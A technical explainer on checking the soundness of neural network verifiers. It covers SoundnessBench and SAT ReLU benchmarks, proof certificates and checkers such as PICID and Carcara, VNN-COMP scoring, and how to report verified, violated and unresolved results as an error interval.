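Anyone can check a "violated" answer by running the network on the input that comes with it. Running the network cannot confirm a "verified" answer, because that answer is a claim about every input in the region.

One check is to give the same query to a second verifier. If that tool finds a counterexample, the first answer was wrong. If it times out, the user has learned nothing. If it also returns "verified", the answer gains some support, but both tools could make the same mistake if they share a library, an optimiser or a misreading of the query file.

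### A benchmark that nobody could refute

In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of vision-transformer queries to VNN-COMP. The team had removed almost every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and no participating tool found a counterexample to the queries in the set. The team behind Marabou, another verifier, reported 100% of the queries as verified. *SoundnessBench* reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

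Some or all of the properties may still be true, but Marabou had not proved them. The competition's scoring could not detect the fault, because no tool had a counterexample.

The benchmark is still in use, though its description in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues now includes a warning that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 2026 claim to have verified every query in it has not been refuted, but neither had Marabou's claim before someone found the fault.

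Benchmark designers can reduce the problem by keeping some queries they know are violated. The CIFAR-100 benchmark deliberately includes queries with adversarial examples, which make up about 18% of the total. But a verifier's attack usually finds these counterexamples before its proof method starts, so a bug in the proof method stays hidden.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

SoundnessBench evades the attack by training networks to have counterexamples that are hard to find. It uses 26 small networks of nine designs, trained on random data with two classes. For each network, it picks ten inputs and trains the network to misclassify a random point near each one, close to a corner of the allowed region.

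The training had two conflicting aims. The network had to misclassify each chosen point by a small margin, so training stopped increasing the wrong class's lead once it reached 0.01. The network also had to classify correctly every perturbed input that a PGD attack found. Fixing the latest attack tended to undo the fixes for earlier ones, so the designers kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexamples stayed hidden in any of the four settings they tried.

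The designers then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each of 5,000 steps. 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples survived. These lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. On two networks where the designers measured the distance, it averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073 per input value, while the allowed perturbations were 0.5 and 0.2.

Every "verified" answer on these 206 queries is wrong. The designers tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. Multiplying their percentages by the number of queries on each network gives these counts:

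| Tool | Queries it supported | False "verified" | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | vision transformers (19), tanh (10) |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | average pooling |
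| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | none |

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly verified 19 of the 20 vision-transformer queries, which fits what happened in that year's competition. Its developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems, but the exact cause remains unknown. The 2024 version doesn't support vision transformers, so the test cannot show whether that bug is gone.

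The average-pooling errors came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. An average-pooling layer replaces small squares of an image with their means. The size of the squares and the spacing between them are separate settings, but auto_LiRPA treated them as equal. When they differed, it computed bounds for the wrong layer and gave no warning. When splitting units, the two tools gave false answers on exactly the same ten queries, so a user who checked one against the other would have found no disagreement. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

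#### What a clean result is worth

A tool can pass this test by proving very little. Each network also has ten ordinary queries with no known counterexample. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou proved none of these on the average-pooling and tanh networks, so passing the test there means almost nothing. Passing means more on the networks that the designers describe as fully connected with four hidden layers, where both tools proved 45% of the ordinary queries.

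The designers also measured how large a bug has to be before the test detects it. They added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. In one version, the tools discarded a random share of the new cases at each step of branch and bound. No false "verified" appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%, depending on the tool and network, so the test would have missed a bug that discarded a third of the new cases on all four networks.

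In the other version, they shrank the input region and the ranges of the hidden units, and the first false answer appeared at a reduction of 26% to 50%. A much smaller reduction is enough to remove the planted counterexamples, which lie within 2% of the edge of the region. The tools probably ran out of time before they could turn the mistake into a false proof. A false answer on SoundnessBench is conclusive evidence of a bug, but a clean result rules out only fairly large bugs, and only in the types of layer tested.

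ACT's developers describe a check of a verifier's intermediate results instead. It runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the values inside the network with the bounds the verifier computed. A single value outside its bounds proves that something is wrong. Suppose a verifier computes that the first hidden unit of h never exceeds 0.3. Running h at x = 0.5 gives 0.5 for that unit, which exposes the error even if the final verdict is right. This check needs no known answers, but it can miss a bound that is wrong only for rare inputs, and it doesn't test the search that combines the bounds.

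### Queries built from logic formulas

The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Edoardo Manino proposed for VNN-COMP, turns each of 100 random 3-SAT formulas into a ReLU network. The correct answer for each network is known because 50 of the formulas are known to have a solution and the other 50 are known to have none. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1.

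Half of the network evaluates the formula, and its output reaches 1 if the input is a solution. The other half checks that the inputs really are 0 or 1, because a value such as 0.5 has no meaning in the formula. Two ReLUs per variable are enough for such a check. For example,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. The query asks for an input where the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct answer is "violated" for 50 queries and "verified" for the other 50.

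A benchmark with both kinds of query is harder to pass by never answering "verified". A tool that did this would make no errors on SoundnessBench's 206 queries, but it would settle at most half of SAT ReLU's. SAT ReLU's counterexamples aren't designed to evade attacks, so Tsao and Talbot switched off the tools' attacks when they used the benchmark. Users can do the same with any benchmark of known violations, if the tool allows it.

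### How the competition scores known answers

VNN-COMP 2025 included both benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team stated that every query in the competition's version of SoundnessBench is violated and that an "unsat" answer probably indicates a bug. The organisers still applied the usual burden of proof. As a result, 30 wrong "unsat" answers, 18 from CORA and 12 from NeuralSAT, counted as correct under the stricter test for counterexamples.

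Readers of those results should count every "unsat" on SoundnessBench as an error, whatever the score. Kaulen and colleagues wrote that future competitions would explore using known answers as the ground truth. The 2026 rules, as Ladner and colleagues give them, still require a tool that reports a violation to prove it. SAT ReLU was still in use that year.

The competition version also lacks a safeguard from the original SoundnessBench, which mixes in 260 ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property is false. If developers know that all of a benchmark's queries are violated, they can avoid errors on it by making their tool never return "unsat", without improving its proof method.

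### How a proof certificate works

Tests can find bugs in a verifier, but they can't show that a particular answer is right, as a proof certificate can. The certificate is a record of the proof, which a separate program called a proof checker goes through line by line. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) explains that this approach is appealing because a checker can be much smaller than a mature verifier, which is such a large and complicated library that proving it correct would be close to infeasible.

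The basic step is to show that a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Take the impossible case of the small network h, with the first unit inactive and the second active, which requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. With both written as upper limits, the inequalities are

x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −0.5.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no x satisfies both. The certificate for this case is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), so the checker multiplies each inequality by 1 and adds the results.

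The same idea works for any number of inequalities. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the standard form. If the inequalities are Av ≤ b, the certificate is a list of multipliers λ, none of them negative, for which

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The first condition means that all the variables cancel, and the second means that what remains is a false statement of the form 0 ≤ (a negative number). Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, so they are called a Farkas vector. A linear-programming solver can supply them when it finds that a problem is infeasible, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

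#### A complete certificate for h

A ReLU network is not linear, so one Farkas vector is rarely enough. The certificate also needs a tree of case splits, with a Farkas vector at the end of each branch. Here is a full certificate for the property that h stays below 0.6, where h = p − 2q, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). We assume a violation, h ≥ 0.6, and split on whether p is active.

| Inequality | Why it holds | Multiplier if x ≤ 0 | Multiplier if x ≥ 0 |
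|---|---|---|---|
| −p + 2q ≤ −0.6 | the assumed violation | 1 | 1 |
| p ≤ 0 | p is inactive | 1 | not available |
| p − x ≤ 0 | p is active and equals x | not available | 1 |
| x − q ≤ 0.5 | a ReLU's output is at least its input | 0 | 1 |
| −q ≤ 0 | a ReLU's output is never negative | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | | 0 ≤ −0.6 | 0 ≤ −0.1 |

Both branches end in a contradiction, so no input makes h reach 0.6. To accept the certificate, a checker has to

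1. confirm that each inequality follows from the network, the input region, the assumed violation or the splits above it;
2. confirm that the splits leave no case out;
3. do the sum at the end of every branch.

The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers. The second step fails if a bug made the verifier drop a branch, and the third fails if rounding made a multiplier wrong enough to matter.

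Verifiers also derive tighter ranges for hidden units, and the certificate has to include proof of these too. If a ReLU's output is at most 5, for example, its input is also at most 5. The certificate lists each such fact, called a lemma, along with its own vector and the rule used to derive it.

Marabou's certificates use a variant of the Farkas vector that tolerates rounding well. The vector combines the network's equations into one equation whose left-hand side should equal zero. The checker uses the range of each variable to calculate the largest value the left-hand side could take. If this is negative, the equation has no solution. The variables don't have to cancel exactly, so a slightly rounded vector can still give a valid proof, provided the checker uses exact arithmetic.

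### What certificates cost

The search may have a great many branches, and a certificate needs at least one vector for each. Lemmas add more vectors. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, measured certificates from Marabou and developed a way to shrink them.

Their method works backwards from the end of each branch and keeps only the lemmas that the proof uses. It then removes more lemmas, starting with those that contribute least, for as long as the sum stays negative. In the certificate for h, the first branch ends at −0.6, but any negative number would do. If a lemma had contributed only 0.2 of that, the proof could use the variable's original, looser range and still end at −0.4.

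These are averages before and after minimization, over queries that every version solved:

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof | Time to check | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
| Digits (CORA benchmark) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |
| Max-pooling network | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | 60.9 s → 59.7 s |

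The digit proofs contain far fewer vectors than the ACAS Xu proofs but take much longer to check. This is probably because the digit network is larger. It has 1,750 ReLUs, compared with 300 for ACAS Xu, and each vector has an entry for every equation in the network. Before minimization, checking a digit proof took longer than the average verification run.

Memory was a more serious limit than time. With 16 GB, the original proof-producing version of Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. Removing unused lemmas during the search eliminated these failures and raised the number of "verified" answers from 82 to 107. Adding a search for slack made the proofs smaller on average, but 11 queries then ran out of memory.

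#### Proofs in a standard format

Marabou's original certificates used their own format. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on Marabou that writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for proofs from logic solvers. This lets an independent program, Carcara, check them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and is not specific to one neural network verifier.

The table shows what happened to the "verified" answers from PICID's parallel version. That version ran on 16 processor cores, with a limit of 90 minutes per query on ACAS Xu and digits and 30 minutes on the others.

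| Benchmark | "Verified" answers | Proof passed | Proof had gaps or failed | Check did not finish | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Control systems | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Digits | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 598 | 527 | 5 | 12 | 54 |

Isac and colleagues report that over 99% of PICID's proofs passed. This figure covers only the proofs for which the check finished. Of all "verified" answers, 88% have a proof that passed, mainly because PICID settled 54 queries while simplifying them, and it writes no proof for that stage.

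The few failures show why the checks are worth running. PICID tests each vector before recording it and marks the step as a gap if the test fails. On one control-system query, PICID returned "verified" but Marabou found a violation. The gaps in PICID's proof showed which parts of the search could contain the error. On two other queries, PICID's tests found no problem, but Carcara rejected the proofs. A rejected proof doesn't mean the property is false, but the query should be treated as unresolved again.

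PICID is much slower than the leading verifiers. It proved 110 ACAS Xu properties with a limit of 90 minutes per query, while the top three tools in the 2026 competition each proved 139 on a nearly identical set with a limit of 116 seconds. PICID lacks the fast bound propagation that the leading tools rely on, and Isac and colleagues consider such methods inherently harder to prove.

A bound from linear propagation is also a sum of inequalities with chosen multipliers. For h, the slope of 0.25 that gave the bound of 0.75 is equivalent to multiplying q ≥ x − 0.5 by 0.5 and q ≥ 0 by 1.5. The difficulty is that each upper line depends on the range of its unit, and in a deep network every range needs its own proof.

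#### Smaller proofs with more work for the checker

NeuralSAT has a different proof format, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer published in 2025. According to Isac and colleagues, its proofs are more compact and leave out more detail. The checker fills in the missing steps by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer solver.

On the ACAS Xu queries, NeuralSAT verified 135 properties in an average of 76 seconds, but checking a proof took an average of 47 minutes. Of the 135 answers, 58 had proofs that passed the check, 22 had proofs whose checks ran out of time or memory, and 55 had no proof. Isac and colleagues had technical trouble generating NeuralSAT's proofs and succeeded only on this benchmark, so the 55 missing proofs may be weak evidence about the format. More fundamentally, the checker's solver uses floating point, so the checker is open to some of the same errors as the verifier.

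Another way to get a smaller proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging units that have similar ranges and using an interval to cover the difference. The certificate then combines a proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

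For example, one could remove q from h and record only that q lies between 0 and 0.5. This leaves p minus some number between 0 and 1, which is easy to show stays below 1.2. The result carries over to h if a second proof establishes the range of q. This smaller network is too crude to show that h stays below 0.8, so the method would have to restore some detail and try again. It tries to produce a proof only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded on the smaller network, so it writes no proofs for failed attempts. Elboher and colleagues present this as work in progress and had not yet measured how much it saves.

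### Who checks the checker?

Marabou's first proof checker was an ordinary C++ program. Komendantskaya points out that this left open whether its floating-point calculations were precise enough and whether its code was correct. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving things about them. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that its code is correct. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

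This reliability limits what the checker can handle. According to Isac and colleagues, it doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. Carcara can handle larger proofs, but nobody has formally verified it. Its users trust it because it is mature, open to inspection and much smaller than PICID. Proofs in the Alethe format offer a way to combine the two, because other programs can translate them for Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small trusted core.

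A more ambitious approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, which makes certificates unnecessary. Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented such a verifier, Rocq-NN-Roll, in 2026, but Isac and colleagues report that it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

The VNN-COMP organisers have named proofs for "unsat" answers as a long-term goal. The 2026 rules did not require them, perhaps because a requirement today would exclude the fastest methods, as the results from PICID suggest.

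### What a checked proof leaves open

A checker can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the inequalities it receives. If those inequalities describe the wrong network or the wrong region, a perfectly valid proof can support a false claim. Take the earlier mistake of entering 0.3 instead of 1 as the upper limit on x, with the claim that h stays below 0.4. In the branch where p is active, the proof adds

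- −p + 2q ≤ −0.4 (the assumed violation)
- p − x ≤ 0
- x ≤ 0.3
- −2q ≤ 0

and gets 0 ≤ −0.1. The other branch also ends in a contradiction. Every sum is right, and any checker that accepts x ≤ 0.3 will pass the proof, but h reaches 0.5. The average-pooling bug could slip through in the same way if the checker took its description of the layer from the faulty library. To catch such errors, the checker has to build the inequalities from the original network and query files. PICID's proofs start after the query has been simplified, so they don't cover mistakes made before that point.

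The query file may also state the wrong property. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car with a neural controller that keeps it from hitting the car in front. If the car is closing the gap at speed v and can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. The network property is that whenever the gap is larger than this, the controller brakes at least as hard as B. A further proof about the cars' motion must then show that this prevents a collision.

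The query must convert metres to the scaled numbers that the network takes as input. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 10 metres. If the network expects distances divided by 100, this is 0.1. If the query's writer divided by 50 instead, the query starts at 0.2, and the proof covers only gaps of more than 20 metres. Checking the certificate would not reveal this error, because the network does have the property as written.

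Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. A certificate covers that rounding only if the query included a large enough safety margin.

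## What to report and how to read it

"Verified" or "violated" means little unless the reader knows which query the tool answered and how. König points out that the field has no agreed rules for evaluating verifiers, and papers leave out different details. The list below covers the details a reader needs to avoid the misreadings described in earlier sections, but it is not an official standard.

### A minimum report

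1. The number of verified, violated and unresolved inputs, with the causes of the unresolved ones. More time may settle a timeout, but it won't help with a layer that the tool does not support. The report should also explain how it counts disagreements between tools. König counted such queries as verified, because some of the tools do not return counterexamples by default. Counting them as unresolved is safer.

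2. Both ends of the interval for the error rate. Readers could calculate them from the counts, but many will look only at the headline figure.

3. The number of inputs and the way the evaluators chose them. One example in MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, the manual page for a function in the MATLAB software, draws 500 test images at random without fixing the random seed, so another run would give different counts. It also draws with replacement, which means that the same image can count twice. A report should mention whether the sample includes images that the network misclassifies.

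4. The perturbation set, including the distance measure, the size, the scale of the pixels and any clipping to valid values. In the same example, the text gives a limit of 0.01 per pixel but the code uses 0.1, and the function verifies only 38 of the 500 images. At 0.01 the same method verifies all of the first 10 test images, and a tighter one verifies 493 of 500. Someone who believed the text would blame the network or the method for what is mostly the effect of a larger perturbation.

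5. The network and query files. As Cordeiro and colleagues note, a verifier checks a translation of the trained network into the ONNX format, not the original. A hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies the version that the tool checked. Roy and colleagues add that people sometimes omit the versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB, although the meaning of a query depends on both. In the 2026 competition, tools fell back on the VNN-LIB 1.0 version of a query when they met something in the 2.0 version that they could not handle.

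6. The time limit, hardware, tool version and settings. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* sets 17 options for one run. One of them has to be "min" where the tool's developers chose "max", because MathWorks' copy of the network has outputs with the opposite sign. Nobody could guess that from the name of the tool. The report should also state whether the limit includes the time a tool takes to start. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues measured startup times from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds and adjusted the limits to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the slowest tool to start would have lost more than half of its time on a 20-second query.

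7. The number format and tolerances of the verifier, the number format of the deployed network, and any safety margin in the query. MathWorks warns that rounding can, in rare cases, put an output outside the computed bounds, and that this also applies to C or C++ code generated from a network.

8. The checks on counterexamples and proofs. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows how a replay can go wrong. The example allows the intruder's speed to vary between 787.5 and 1,200 feet per second, and an attack finds a counterexample at 801.7. But the example then replays a different input, with a speed of 765.4, which is outside the allowed range. The original counterexample may well be valid, but this replay does not confirm it.

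9. Whether any guarantee is probabilistic and, if so, the confidence level and whether it applies to each input or to all of them together. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's table of "unsat" answers has one total per tool, so a reader can't tell how many of those answers are proofs.

### The list filled in

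Suppose a team evaluates a network that reads handwritten digits on parcels. All of the details below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 of 10,000 test images, random sample without replacement, seed 7, misclassified images included |
| Perturbation | at most 2/255 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, clipped to that scale |
| Misclassified without perturbation | 60 |
| Other images with a confirmed counterexample | 140 |
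| Verified | 700 |
| Unresolved | 100 (82 timeouts, 9 out of memory, 6 crashes, 3 counterexamples that failed on replay) |
| Adversarial error | 20.0% to 30.0% on these images; about 17.5% to 32.8% in the wider population |
| Files | hashes of the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, with the version of each format |
| Tool | Tool A, version 2.1; settings file attached; settings chosen on 50 other images |
| Time and hardware | 300 seconds per image, not counting startup; one GPU with 24 GB of memory |
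| Verifier's arithmetic | float32 without outward rounding; required margin of 0.001 for the ideal network |
| Deployed network's arithmetic | float32 on a GPU; no proved limit on its rounding error |
| Check on counterexamples | replay on the deployed software, with a strict check that each input is in the region |
| Check on proofs | no certificates; a second verifier proved 88 of 100 randomly chosen "verified" answers and timed out on 12 |
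| Probabilistic guarantees | none |

Tool A originally reported 143 counterexamples, but three of them did not violate the property on replay. The team can't count those three images as violated without a working counterexample, or as verified without a proof.

Breaking down the unresolved images by cause shows what would narrow the interval. A longer time limit can help only with the 82 timeouts. Fixing all the other causes would narrow it by at most 1.8 percentage points.

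An engineer could get this summary:

> The adversarial error is between 20.0% and 30.0% on 1,000 random test images, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The exact value is unknown because Tool A left 100 of the images unresolved after up to 300 seconds each. The proofs do not cover rounding in the deployed network.

A non-specialist needs the same three groups without the terminology:

> Of 1,000 test pictures, the system gets 200 wrong, either as they are or after a tiny change. For another 700, a checking program found that no such change would cause an error. For the remaining 100, the check was inconclusive.

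The second sentence omits the caveat about rounding, which would be of little use to a non-specialist. It mentions the 100 undecided pictures because a reader would otherwise have to guess whether they belong with the 200 or the 700.

### Which end of the interval to use

Someone deciding whether to accept a network should use the upper end of the error range, which counts every unresolved image as an error. If the parcel company's limit is 35%, the network passes even after allowing for sampling error. If the limit is 15%, it fails, because the lower end for the wider population is 17.5%.

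A limit of 25% falls inside the interval, so the results do not show whether the network meets it. The team could spend more computing time on the 100 unresolved images. Verifying 50 of them would bring the upper end for this test set down to 25%. The team would need to verify 76 to bring the upper end for the wider population below 25%.

Comparing training methods requires both the lower and upper bounds on each network's robust accuracy, because if the intervals overlap, either network could be more robust. A buyer who needs proof of robustness can still choose the network with the higher verified accuracy.

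The lower end is the useful one for finding faults, and the failing images matter more than the percentage. Developers can study the 200 known failures and try stronger attacks on the 100 unresolved images. An unsound tool is acceptable for this job if someone replays every counterexample it returns. The upper end only shows how many more of these images could fail.

### What a toolbox's labels mean

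MathWorks' function returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven", and the code in NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* prints SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN. "Violated" can have a much narrower meaning than the corresponding outcome in this report, even though both sets of labels look equivalent to the report's three outcomes.

For networks in MATLAB's own format, the function computes bounds and does not search for counterexamples. MathWorks explains that it returns "violated" when every output the network can produce in the region belongs to a wrong class. This can happen if the user supplies the wrong label for an image. If only some of the allowed changes cause a misclassification, the result is "unproven".

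A count of "0 violated" therefore says almost nothing about robustness. MathWorks compares two networks on 200 images:

| Network | Verified | Violated | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial training | 154 | 0 | 46 |
| Without adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Based on these counts alone, the adversarial error could be anywhere from 0% to 23% for the first network and from 0% to 100% for the second. Attacking the unproven images would probably raise the lower bounds, as would counting the unperturbed images that each network misclassifies.

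A property reported as "unproven" may be true or false, as the ACAS Xu example shows. With an uncertainty of 8% in the two aircraft's speeds, the default method returned "unproven", but the property was true. The function verified it after MathWorks split the region in two, and also when it used α-CROWN on the whole region. With an uncertainty of 25%, even α-CROWN returned "unproven", and an attack reported a counterexample on its eighth attempt.

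The same function can also call α,β-CROWN for networks in ONNX or PyTorch format. When it does, it runs a PGD attack, so "violated" can mean that the attack found a counterexample. In MathWorks' example with 20 images, 13 are violated, 4 verified and 3 unproven. The example skips the complete verifier and uses only plain CROWN bounds, so no branch-and-bound search was run on the 3 unproven images. A paper that described this run as "verified with α,β-CROWN" would make the verification sound much more thorough than it was.

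### Repairing common phrases

Most misleading phrases become accurate with one more number or a few more words. The table uses the parcel network where it can.

| Phrase | What it supports | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified accuracy 70%" | the adversarial accuracy is at least 70%, if the proofs are right | "Verified accuracy is 70.0%, with another 10.0% unresolved" |
| "30% vulnerable" | the tool did not verify 30% of the images | "20% fail, and another 10% are unresolved" |
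| "No adversarial example found" | one particular search failed | "1,000 restarts of PGD found no counterexample; we have no proof of robustness" |
| "0 violated" | depends on whether the tool looked for counterexamples | "0 violated and 46 unproven; we did not run an attack" |
| "The exact maximum is 0.5" | usually, that a solver closed the gap to within its tolerance | "The ideal network's maximum is between 0.5000 and 0.5001, including the verifier's rounding error" |
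| "The maximum safe perturbation is 0.06" | 0.06 is the largest size that the tool verified | "Robust up to at least 0.06; the tool did not verify 0.065" |

The second phrase is the most misleading because it attributes the tool's limits to the network. By the same reasoning, MathWorks' network without adversarial training would be "100% vulnerable", even though the function found no failure on any image.

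The last phrase comes from a MathWorks example meant to find the largest change an image can tolerate before its predicted class changes. The code tries values from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005, and the last one it verifies is 0.06, which is only a lower bound on the robustness radius.

### What the competition score rewards

VNN-COMP discourages guessing by awarding 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for an unresolved query and −150 for a wrong answer. It gives no bonus for speed, so a tool gains no points by stopping before the time limit.

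Before computing the final score, the organisers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100, so every benchmark has the same weight. One benchmark in the main track has 12 queries and another has 1,080. If the best tool answers all of them correctly, one correct answer adds 8.3 points on the small benchmark and 0.09 on the large one. A wrong answer subtracts 125 points on the small one and 1.4 on the large one.

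This helps explain how NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026 despite 94 penalties, since 86 of them were on the largest benchmark. The same number of errors spread over smaller benchmarks would have lowered its score far more. A tool's rank is therefore a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes.

Equal weighting also rewards tools that support many kinds of network. Bright settled 2,048 queries without a penalty but came seventh. CORA settled 1,776 with one penalty and came sixth, and NNV settled 1,991 with none and came fifth. By the organisers' count, Bright took part in 11 benchmarks, CORA in 13 and NNV in 19. Someone who needs to verify only the types of network Bright supports should look at the results on the benchmarks Bright entered instead of the overall ranking.

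Developers in the competition see the benchmarks beforehand and can adjust their tools to them. NNV's team chooses a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's team reports that it does no tuning. König tested every tool with its default settings, as a typical user might. The competition results show what a tool can do when its developers set it up, so a new user may not get the same results.

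Agate's 955 penalties left it with a final score of 0. Its developer attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid. A user would notice such a bug the first time they replayed a counterexample, but would not notice a false "verified" that way, though it carries the same 150-point penalty. The published results would be much more useful if they counted the two faults separately.

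### What the standards cover

Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB makes it clearer which problem a verifier has solved. It also defines a common command-line interface for running verifiers and checking what they support (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*).

One improvement is that a query must declare the type of its numbers, such as float32. If its author declares the type "real", the verifier may treat the network as a function of real numbers, and the author accepts that the result may not hold for the network that runs in floating point. Most current verifiers need to treat the network this way. If a report quotes the declared type, readers can tell whether a claim is about the network in real arithmetic or in floating point.

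The new version is less helpful for partial results. Under Roy and colleagues' definition, a verifier either finds the query unsatisfiable or returns input values that satisfy it. The definition does not cover timeouts, causes of failure or the best bound so far, so authors who want to report these still need to publish them separately.

The command for reporting what a tool supports could reduce the number of results left unresolved because a tool does not support a network's structure. The VNN-LIB project's Solver Database installs each registered verifier, queries its capabilities and stores the output for that release. Users can then search for tools that handle a particular type of layer or arithmetic, and could rule out unsuitable ones before spending computing time on them.

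In a project called ForMuLA, which ended in a 2023 report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tested formal methods, a family of techniques that includes neural network verification. Their test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability and robustness, but that the tools need to scale better. Its summary does not recommend specific tools or explain how to count queries that a tool leaves unresolved.

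That gap will matter more if verification becomes part of certification. In a presentation on the project, Cofer (2023) describes formal methods as an anticipated way to comply with some of EASA's certification objectives. An applicant would then need a rule for unresolved queries, preferably agreed before the results are in. The cautious rule is to treat each unresolved query as an unmet requirement until the applicant supplies a proof or restricts the conditions in which the network may operate. The same advice applies to anyone using ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks.

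### One number or a range?

A single number is easier to compare, remember and put in a table. Verified accuracy is a reasonable choice because it is clearly defined and conservative. A competition also needs one score per tool to name a winner. König objects that ranking by total score makes one tool look best at everything, when other tools may settle queries that the winner does not.

Experiments with the general public suggest that reporting a range does little to make work look unreliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a statement of uncertainty regarded the figure as less certain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. The drop came mostly from verbal statements of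 uncertainty, not from numerical ranges. This favours writing "20% to 30%" over "about 25%, although this is uncertain".

The evidence is indirect, because these experiments were about topics such as migration and global warming, and the participants were not engineers reading test results. The ranges were also statistical, and a statistical range usually leaves some chance that the true value lies outside it. A verifier's interval contains the true value if every verdict is right, but it gives no reason to think that one value inside it is more likely than another.

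*At home on the range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ widely in which values inside a range they consider likely. When they were also given a best estimate, more people assumed that values near it were the most likely. Authors should therefore avoid giving the midpoint of a verification interval, which readers may mistake for a best estimate. For the parcel network the midpoint would be 25%, but nobody has any evidence that half of the unresolved images have counterexamples.

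A practical compromise is to report verified accuracy as the main result and put the unresolved share beside it, as in "70.0% verified, 10.0% unresolved". Verified accuracy can still be used for ranking, and readers who need the interval can add the two numbers to get its upper end. If a table has room for only one column, the unresolved share can go in brackets after the verified accuracy.
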